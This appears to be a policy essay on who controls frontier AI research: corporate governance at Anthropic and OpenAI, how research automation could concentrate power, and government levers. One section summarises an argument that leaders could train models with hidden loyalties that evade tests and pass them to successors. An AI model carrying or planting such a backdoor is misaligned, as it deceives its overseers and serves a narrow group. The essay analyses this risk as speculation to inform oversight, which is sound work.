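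The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023, holds a second special share, Class T. This share lets the Trust elect and remove four of the seven directors, while the founders' votes decide the other three seats. Anthropic describes the trustees as independent people with no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

The Trust has five seats, one of them vacant, and none of the four trustees made a career in AI research. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists them as Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

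The Trust cannot directly dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, under the prospectus, the Trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy, so it has to work through the board. Suppose the trustees wanted to replace Amodei because he had refused to halt a dangerous training run. They could replace any of their four directors who disagreed, and those four could then outvote the other three. Amodei would lose his job but could remain a director, because the founders choose who holds his seat.

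In early October 2026, the trustees would have found it harder to have Dario Amodei removed as chief executive. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, names only three directors chosen by the Trust: Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The Trust's fourth seat was empty, and the other three directors were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei could apparently have blocked his own dismissal if the board had split three to three. The trustees would therefore have needed to fill the empty seat first.

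According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board also has a safety and risk committee. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a board generally decides what powers its committees have. Such a committee can therefore stop a project only while most directors allow it.

### Who can overrule the Trust

When Anthropic set up the Trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Critics worried that an activist investor might buy enough shares to do this, or that Amazon and Google might do it together. Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, so outsiders cannot check the exact conditions. According to loops, the charter before the listing let shareholders convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only if the Trust agreed, so any way around the trustees must be in the trust agreement.

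The listing seems to have given insiders more of this power. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters and no right to profits. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Amazon and Google would struggle to do the same because they hold mainly non-voting shares. If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees can resist investors but not a chief executive who has the support of both his co-founders and his staff.

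The balance will change as founders leave. If six remain and split three to three, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The Class F share lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the Trust would keep choosing most of the board and would no longer face a founders' majority. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, though he thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. According to KSL, the board would also become staggered after the founders leave, meaning that only some directors would come up for election each year. This slows down anyone trying to take over the board.

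### OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Since October 2025 a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the public benefit corporation that runs OpenAI's business. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, but it appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. When the new structure began, all but one of the Foundation's own directors also sat on the company's board, so in practice they supervised themselves.

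The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee, which can block the release of a model. But agents can do research inside OpenAI for months before a release, or without one. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus. A public version would show how much of this arrangement OpenAI intends to keep after a listing.

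At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes but do not run the company day to day. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in early 2026, are each chief executive and controlling shareholder.

| Company | Who chooses the board | Can the board remove an unwilling chief executive? | Who can stop a training run |
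|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Trust (four seats) and the founders (three) | Yes, if the Trust's four directors agree | Management or the board |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Yes, if the Foundation does not replace the directors first | Management or the board; the Foundation's safety committee can block a release |
| Alphabet | Shareholders, among whom Page and Brin have a majority if they vote together | Yes, if Page and Brin accept it | Management of Google or DeepMind, or the board |
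| Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | Only if he lets the decision stand | Zuckerberg, or a board he can replace |
| SpaceX | Musk, who had about 79% of the votes in 2025 | Only if he lets the decision stand | Musk, or a board he can replace |

DeepMind's leaders negotiated with Google for years for more independence, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. DeepMind depended on Google for money and chips, so it had little leverage except that its researchers might leave.

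### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors learned how much power their formal right to dismiss the chief executive gave them. A nonprofit board controlled the company at the time. Investors could not vote on its members, and Microsoft had no seat despite having committed about $13 billion.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave few details. The four were Sutskever, the entrepreneurs Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who later became the lead author of the workshop report on automated research. Brockman resigned the same day.

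By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman a new research lab and promised jobs to any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, D'Angelo, kept his seat.

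The directors gave way because they would otherwise have been left in charge of a company with hardly any staff. Nobody had outvoted them or taken them to court. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable, since Microsoft had the chips and a licence to use OpenAI's technology. The employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

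The directors might have kept more support if they had explained Altman's dismissal better. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly withheld information. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority over a manager who knew far more than they did. A law firm's review for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal.

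The same review found that the directors had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. The episode therefore shows how hard it can be to remove a popular chief executive, but staff might have reacted differently to an order to stop a dangerous training run. At Anthropic, if Mowshowitz is right, an alliance of founders and employees could overrule the Trust by voting, without having to threaten to leave.

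### From the executives to the experiment

Boards rarely choose research questions. The fullest public description of how a frontier developer chooses them comes from an autumn 2025 interview with Brockman about OpenAI's process. The top executives, including Altman, decided how to divide computing power between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research share among projects, and a small operations team moved chips between groups as needs changed. Brockman described the process as "pain and suffering" because every team wanted more computing power.

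Top managers mostly decide how much a line of research can attempt, leaving team leaders to decide what to try. If executives assign 60% of the chips to research, and the research leaders give 10% of those to work on long tasks, that project gets 6% of the company's compute. Its leader then chooses which experiments to run, and the executives may never hear about the ideas the team drops.

A team leader can be free to choose experiments and still be unable to pursue a research question properly. Leike's Superalignment team at OpenAI chose its own research problems, but others decided whether to grant its requests for chips. At Meta, Zuckerberg set up a new superintelligence division in 2025 and recruited many of its researchers himself. Yann LeCun, Meta's long-serving chief AI scientist, who considered language models a dead end, left later that year to start a company based on a different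 approach.

Companies have written procedures for the most dangerous steps. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in 2024, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether to continue training or release a model. They had to share the decision with the board and the Trust before going ahead, but did not need their consent. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group made recommendations and management decided, subject to oversight by the safety and security committee. Under both policies, the people accountable for the company's growth also made the first decision on whether to stop.

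Much of the process is secret. Anthropic publishes the share of AI R&D compute that goes to safety in a sample week, but not who set that share or which requests managers turned down. Google, Meta and SpaceX publish less. None of the five companies regularly discloses how it divides compute among research projects, or how often experiments came from an agent's proposal rather than a person's. Outsiders can therefore identify who has authority at the top of a company much more easily than who used it in a particular case.

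### What researchers can achieve by leaving

Researchers at frontier developers have unusual leverage because few people can do their work and rivals will pay them very highly. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company helped the US military analyse drone footage, and some resigned. In response, Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, though it dropped that promise in 2025.

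Resignation can also create a competitor. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly because they disagreed about its direction, and started a rival company where they controlled their own research. Resigning in protest may also leave the disputed decision to colleagues who object less.

Leaving an AI company has often been expensive. In May 2024 Piper reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements never to criticise the company, and had threatened to take back their vested shares if they refused. OpenAI abandoned the practice after her article. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risks without retaliation. In 2026 about 1,300 people signed the statement on pacing automated research.

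Anthropic's listing has made it easier for staff to leave. According to The Tech Portal, non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, although most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. Employees who have already sold several million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign over a principle, though those still waiting to sell have a reason to keep quiet until they can.

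Automation could weaken this leverage considerably. If each of a company's 1,000 researchers runs one project and half of them quit, the company loses half its research. But if agents let each person supervise three projects, the remaining 500 could run 1,500, more than the full staff ran before, provided they had enough chips and knew the work well enough. A threat like the one in November 2023 would then put much less pressure on a board.

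Automation would not always help the chief executive, because a board that wanted a new one could also survive a staff walkout more easily. But in the usual case, where managers want to go ahead and some researchers object, automation favours the managers.

This effect is limited for now because agents still cannot make the most important contributions to model training. Until they can, automation may even strengthen the few people who can judge a research programme, since each of them directs more work than before. It does little for the far more numerous engineers whose tasks agents have taken over. At Anthropic the number of employees also matters formally, because the company issues Class E shares to its staff. Executives decide whom to hire, and if the company needs fewer people, fewer will have a vote on the Trust.

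### Should investors have less say than founders?

Two people familiar with the matter told The Information that Anthropic's leaders prepared the extra votes to protect themselves from pressure by outside shareholders (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). Holding back a new model could bring such pressure, because Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models and would lose a lot of money. The Class F share prevents shareholders with a majority from using a general vote to replace the directors or accept a takeover bid in response.

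The founders have less to gain from a high share price than most controlling owners, because each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. The remaining 20% would still be worth about $4 billion per founder at the offering price.

Such structures are also common and have not obviously harmed investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4. The figures do not show that the structure caused the returns, because investors may accept weak voting rights only from founders whose companies already look exceptional. They also do not measure how carefully the companies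 behaved.

The case against insulating founders from shareholders is that it also blocks shareholders who want more caution. A pension fund that owns a small piece of nearly every large company would suffer from an AI accident that damaged the whole economy, and might prefer a slower pace than Anthropic's founders do. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders and that the structure makes it harder to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Founders can also change their minds. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards months before it had any public shareholders who could have pushed it to.

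Insulation from shareholders only partly insulates a company from the market. Customers can leave for a better model, and Anthropic has to pay most of its compute bills however its founders vote. Amodei has said he would like the company to borrow as well, according to The Korea Times, and lenders can attach conditions to a loan without owning shares. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from before the prospectus became public, considers who could make Anthropic hold back its next training run. It rules out the company's own scaling policy, its customers, its compute partners and its public shareholders, leaving only the Trust as a possibility.

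On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His co-founders and the directors whom the Trust elects could hold him to that. Under Delaware law, shareholders with at least $2 million of stock can sue if they think the directors have failed to weigh the public benefit against profit, but people who own no shares cannot, even if the company's decisions harm them.

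## Would automated research put control in fewer hands?

People who own no shares in an AI company depend on its directors, employees and rivals to keep its leaders in check. Automated research could weaken all three checks. A company would need fewer people, so fewer could see what it was doing and refuse to help. Its leaders could make more decisions centrally, because AI would give them knowledge now scattered among their staff. And a company slightly ahead of its rivals could pull far ahead.

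### Fewer people to see, object or refuse

Suppose a chief executive orders something improper, and each person who learns of it has an independent 2% chance of telling the board, a regulator or a journalist. If 200 people have to know, the chance that at least one speaks up is 98%. If ten people and a few thousand obedient AI agents can do the job, the chance falls to 18%. Ten people are also easier to bribe or threaten than 200, and less likely to include someone who notices the plan is foolish.

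Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, made a similar argument about power in general in an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi. Anyone who wants to run Amazon or invade a country today needs many people to cooperate, which limits what they can attempt. Amazon employs about 1.5 million people, and the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Hadshar expects this limit to disappear once AI systems can do the work.

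*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) considers an extreme outcome, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. It names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt this. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Leaders could train such systems to obey them personally, build secret loyalty to themselves into systems that others use, or deny others access to the most powerful systems.

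Automated research would make it easier to plant a hidden loyalty in a model. A chief executive could order the agents that build the next model to make it favour his interests in ways that tests would not reveal. Human researchers who write, review and test the changes could block such an order, but if agents did this work and obeyed him, hardly anyone else would need to know. The company could then sell the model to government departments and armed forces, and use it to train a successor with the same loyalty.

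This scenario is speculative and would be hard to carry out. Armed forces would presumably test a system before trusting it with weapons, and coups in mature democracies are extremely rare. A plotter would also have to be confident that the AI was loyal to him and had no aims of its own, which developers cannot yet establish about their models.

Control could become concentrated even if nobody intends it. A company that replaces researchers with AI agents to save money also loses people who might have objected to its plans. It could hire more people to oversee the agents, or use some of the agents to audit its executives' decisions, but the executives would have to agree to either.

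### Moving the team's knowledge to headquarters

A chief executive who tried to choose every experiment at a frontier developer today would probably choose badly, because team leaders know things the executive doesn't, such as which results to distrust and why a promising method failed. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued similarly in 1945 that central planners could not run a whole economy efficiently, because much of the knowledge they would need is local, fleeting or hard to put into words.

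Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this case for leaving decisions to people on the spot. In their model, a headquarters works with two local managers, as in a café chain with two branches. The managers put in effort that no contract can fully specify. A manager who owns her café can fall back on it if she and headquarters can't agree on how to divide the profits, so she has more reason to put in effort. But headquarters may be able to coordinate the cafés better if it owns both.

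The result depends on two numbers. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, while α is the fraction of that value she could obtain without headquarters. In the part of her incentive that depends on ownership, headquarters' ownership gives her λ/6, and her own gives her 1/6 + α/2. Central ownership is therefore better for her incentive if:

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α

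Headquarters' incentive is at least as strong when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better overall under this condition. If a manager could get 20% of the value on her own, coordination would have to raise the value of her effort by more than 60%. If she could get nothing on her own, any gain from coordination would be enough.

All this assumes that headquarters can obtain the manager's knowledge. If the knowledge stays in her head, headquarters cannot run her café without her, and local ownership is better. AI can turn such knowledge into records and models that headquarters can copy. At an AI company, agents could log every experiment and another model could search the logs. Top managers could then make choices they now leave to team leaders.

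Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that powerful AI will lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find early evidence largely consistent with this, but the existing studies cover only less powerful AI. Research may be harder to centralise than a café chain, because good judgement about untried ideas is not recorded in any log.

Even if executives succeed in centralising research, they might not gain all the control that team leaders lose. If they rely on a model to summarise ten thousand experiments, much of the real authority may pass to the model.

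### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose one developer is four months ahead of its closest rival when it fully automates its research. The rival reaches the same point four months later. If automation has not changed the leader's pace, the leader is still four months ahead. If automation has doubled its pace, the lead has grown to eight months of progress, measured at the old pace, and if it has made research ten times faster, the lead is forty months.

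GPT-4 was the best public model forty months before November 2026. If progress had been steady since then, a forty-month gap would be roughly the difference between GPT-4 and today's best agents.

In calendar time, though, the leader is still only four months ahead. If the rival also automates and works at the same pace, it will reach every level of capability four months after the leader. The rival can catch up if the leader stops for four months, or if it moves faster by copying some of the leader's results. If the rival worked at twelve times the old pace and the leader at ten, the rival would close a gap of forty months' research at the old pace in twenty months.

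The gap also shrinks if the acceleration ends. Suppose both companies return to the old pace once they have found the easy improvements. The leader slows down first, the rival reaches the same point four months later, and the gap returns to four months of progress. But a rival with fewer chips may never reach the leader's pace. If it moves at five times the old pace while the leader moves at ten, it falls behind by another five months of progress every month.

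### When progress feeds on itself

Automated research may not proceed at a constant pace. Better AI systems make better researchers, which speeds up progress, but the easiest discoveries come first, which slows it down. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates these opposing effects with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. Each time their papers double the software's efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

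| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Papers needed and time taken, if ideas get harder quickly | Papers needed and time taken, if ideas get harder slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

Eth and Davidson use *r* for the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the one before, so progress speeds up even on a fixed stock of chips, whereas it slows down if *r* is below 1.

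If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days when *r* is 0.7, and 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days when *r* is 3.

The effect of a four-month lead depends heavily on these rates. With *r* at 0.7, the leader's software is about seven times as good as the rival's when the rival automates, but only about twice as good eight months later, assuming the rival follows the same path. With *r* at 3, the leader's progress in the model becomes infinite after 81 days. In reality physical limits would stop it, but the leader might reach them before the rival had automated.

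Eth and Davidson estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole is 1 to 4. But researchers' computing power grew throughout the period these estimates cover. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their range to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips, which leaves open whether progress would accelerate.

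Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback in today's partly automated research is already strong enough to sustain itself. They rate models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of training algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and each further doubling takes twice as much research effort. Progress would therefore sustain itself if a 4.5-point gain made research twice as productive, or about 15% per point.

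Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain in research productivity at around 9% per point. Claude models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. At 9% per point, doubling algorithmic efficiency makes research only about 1.5 times as productive, so the next doubling takes longer unless the company adds people or chips. A company can therefore double its pace, as METR estimates Anthropic has, without its progress becoming self-sustaining.

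The conclusion is sensitive to how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but also cite an estimate of ten. If research effort still triples each year, the higher estimate means that each further doubling of efficiency takes only about 1.4 times as much effort as the last. A 1.5-fold gain in productivity would then be just enough. In a note for METR (2026), two of these researchers call the paper's calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

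### Who gains from each feedback loop

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three feedback loops, in which AI could improve software, design better chips and, with robots, build more chips. They expect the software loop to start first, because it needs no factories, followed by chip technology and then chip production. Each added loop requires more companies and countries.

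| Loops at work | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who would have power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | Owners of existing chips and algorithms, most likely in the US |
| Software and chip technology | Many months, to make enough new chips | About 75% | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
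| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years, to build factories | About 90% | All of these, plus mining, construction and energy companies, including in China and the Gulf states |

Davidson and colleagues describe the probabilities as very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

The software loop poses the greatest risk of concentrating power because it could give one company an enormous advantage before that company needed anyone else's cooperation. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so a supplier could interrupt the process if it acted in time. In the example where *r* is 3, the leader would reach physical limits in 81 days, which is shorter than the 90 days' notice SpaceX has to give Anthropic.

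Growth could become explosive even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, because a richer economy can spend more on research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this spending in its model. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of work in other sectors produced unlimited growth within six years.

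That path would leave more people able to object, because factories and data centres need land, power and permits. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from The Economist.

### Why leads have been short so far

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest public model for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and models from Google and OpenAI have also held the top place since. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months.

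Rivals can learn a lot from seeing that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid most of the reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar results, and published its method. Developers can also train models on a rival's answers, which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing.

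Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Limited compute also slows a leader, because some new algorithms only help in larger training runs. Better software may then achieve little until the leader gets more chips.

Automated research may also improve AI unevenly. Agents could become much better at coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, without improving as much at business, politics or strategy. A company with such agents might have far better algorithms than its rivals but only a modest advantage in the wider world.

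Automation could weaken some of these limits on a lead. If the leader kept its strongest model for internal research, rivals would have none of that model's answers to copy. And if agents did most of the work, fewer employees would know enough to help a competitor.

The four-month lag also compares released models, so it may understate the gap between companies' internal models. If the leaders have doubled their pace while the lag has stayed at four months, open-weight models are now twice as far behind in capability.

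### Would fewer developers be easier to oversee?

An inspector with a limited budget can watch two companies more closely than twenty. 80,000 Hours points out that a sole developer would also face no competitive pressure to cut corners on safety, and that terrorists would have fewer chances to misuse dangerous capabilities if only one organisation had them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, adding teams usually made disaster more likely.

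But competition also helps an inspector. If two companies get different results from the same safety test, the inspector knows to ask why. An employee who reports wrongdoing can look for work at a rival, and customers can switch to one. If there were only one developer, the inspector might depend on it both for information and for the AI tools needed to understand that information. Fewer developers make oversight easier only if the inspector is independent of them and has the power to stop them.

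The contest to become the last developer could also be more dangerous than the present one, because coming second would cost a company more.

### How to recognise a lasting lead

The time a rival takes to match what the leader could already do is a better sign of a durable lead than the size of the gap in capability. In the earlier example, the gap grew from four months of progress to forty, even though the rival stayed exactly four months behind in time. If that delay lengthens from four months to six and then nine, the leader is pulling away. To see this early, an observer would have to compare the companies' internal models as well as the ones they sell.

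The gap between the leader and its rival also depends on whether the leader's software keeps doubling faster without extra chips. If each doubling takes longer than the last, the rival will probably narrow the gap. If each takes less time, the rival may be far behind before it can respond.

The source of the lead also matters, because it affects how long the lead lasts. A rival that lacks only the leader's ideas may catch up soon after seeing a new product or hiring a few researchers, but one that can't get enough chips will stay behind for as long as the shortage lasts, even if it knows the leader's methods.

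Even an explosive lead in software could be temporary. If the leader reaches the physical limits of its chips, a rival with similar chips could reach the same limits four months later. The lead lasts if the leader uses those four months to secure something the rival cannot copy, such as most of the next generation of chips, control of essential infrastructure or political power.

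## How much can governments steer?

A company that wanted to turn a short lead into lasting power would need chips, electricity and political support, and a government can withhold all three. It is harder for a government to choose what the company's agents study, because most of the powers governments have used so far let officials stop an activity, and few let them set a goal.

| Lever | Can it set research goals? | Can it block? |
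|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Mainly for work the government pays for | Yes, among government suppliers |
| Public research programmes | Yes, for the programme's own work | No |
| Export controls | No | Yes, for foreign buyers and foreign staff |
| Permits for power and data centres | No, but officials can attach conditions | Yes |
| Emergency powers | Partly, by ordering a company to supply something | Depends on the law |
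| Public ownership | Yes, with enough votes | Yes, with enough votes or a veto |

### The Pentagon as a customer

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For Anthropic, that maximum is about 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. A customer of that size can ask for a special version of a model but has little influence over the rest of the research.

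In February 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth asked Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. On 3 March, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which allows the Pentagon to bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it.

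He made the designation under two laws, and courts have upheld it under only one. The first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary". In August a federal court in California struck down the designation under that law, finding that it unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers risks from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one.

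The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse a task during an operation and cost lives. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

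Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The second designation stays in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it.

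The designation has worked better as a punishment than as a way to get what the Pentagon wanted. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, but eight months after the designation it was still fighting in court. The ruling could also influence research, because it gives developers that want defence work a reason to train models that refuse less. The majority reasoned that Anthropic's training methods could constrain military operations even if the company could not alter the model afterwards. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could now use the same power against any American supplier whose usage limits conflict with its needs.

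### Export controls on a model

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone.

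Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a researcher at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help with cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive told officials. Anthropic replied that the same weakness affected models that had been on sale for months, and argued that applying this standard to every developer would halt nearly all releases.

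On 26 June Lutnick let a list of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own. For two weeks before that, a trade rule had covered some of the people who build the models. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Republic World, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*).

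The episode shows that officials can stop a leading model within hours and make its return depend on their approval, without a new law. It is less certain that existing law allows this. Lawmakers wrote export rules for goods and information that cross borders, but Claude stays on its servers and foreign customers use it over the internet. Either way, the controls restricted who could use two finished models and gave officials no say in what Anthropic studied next.

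Chip controls have a similar limit. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the restrictions were a bigger problem for his company than money. A chip shortage gives researchers a reason to look for methods that need less computing power, a goal that American officials did not choose and probably would not have wanted.

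### The Genesis Mission

Governments come closest to setting the direction of research when they run public programmes, because officials choose the questions. President Trump created the largest recent example, the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025. Under the order, the US Department of Energy is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with advanced AI models. Banyan Hill's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*, an investment newsletter, quotes the order as calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

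The order gave the department 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology, materials and semiconductors. It also included plans for AI agents that would test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. Through the order, the government directs automated research, but mostly research that uses AI rather than research on building better AI.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also loose. In the 1940s the US government paid for the bomb, owned the plants and decided what they were for. In 2026 private companies own the leading AI models, and the Department of Energy partners with those companies. A public programme may still be the best way to pay for public goods that companies neglect, such as early warning of epidemics.

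### Permits, emergency orders and shares

Permits for data centres and power lines give governments little control over research, because the same chips can serve customers one day and run experiments the next. Officials can attach conditions, however. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres to companies that would supply enough new clean power to match their use. That condition affected the source of the electricity but not the research done with it. President Trump revoked the order that July.

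Two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, have proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) object to this in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They argue that a moratorium would slow AI research and also leave less computing power for other uses of AI.

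Emergency powers let a government demand something specific. In 2020 Trump used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to order General Motors to make ventilators. In January 2024 the Biden administration used the same law to collect information from frontier developers. The administration proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalized it, according to Fist and colleagues. A president might also order a developer to put government work first. Ordering a known product, such as a ventilator, is easier than ordering a safety method nobody has invented, though an order could at least secure compute to look for one.

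Owning shares may bring little control. The US government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025 but accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. At US Steel it obtained a single "golden share", which lets the president veto steps such as moving the headquarters abroad. To set a developer's research agenda, a government would need a majority of the votes. Buying every Class A share in Anthropic would give it only 49.9% of them.

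### The Super Intelligence Force

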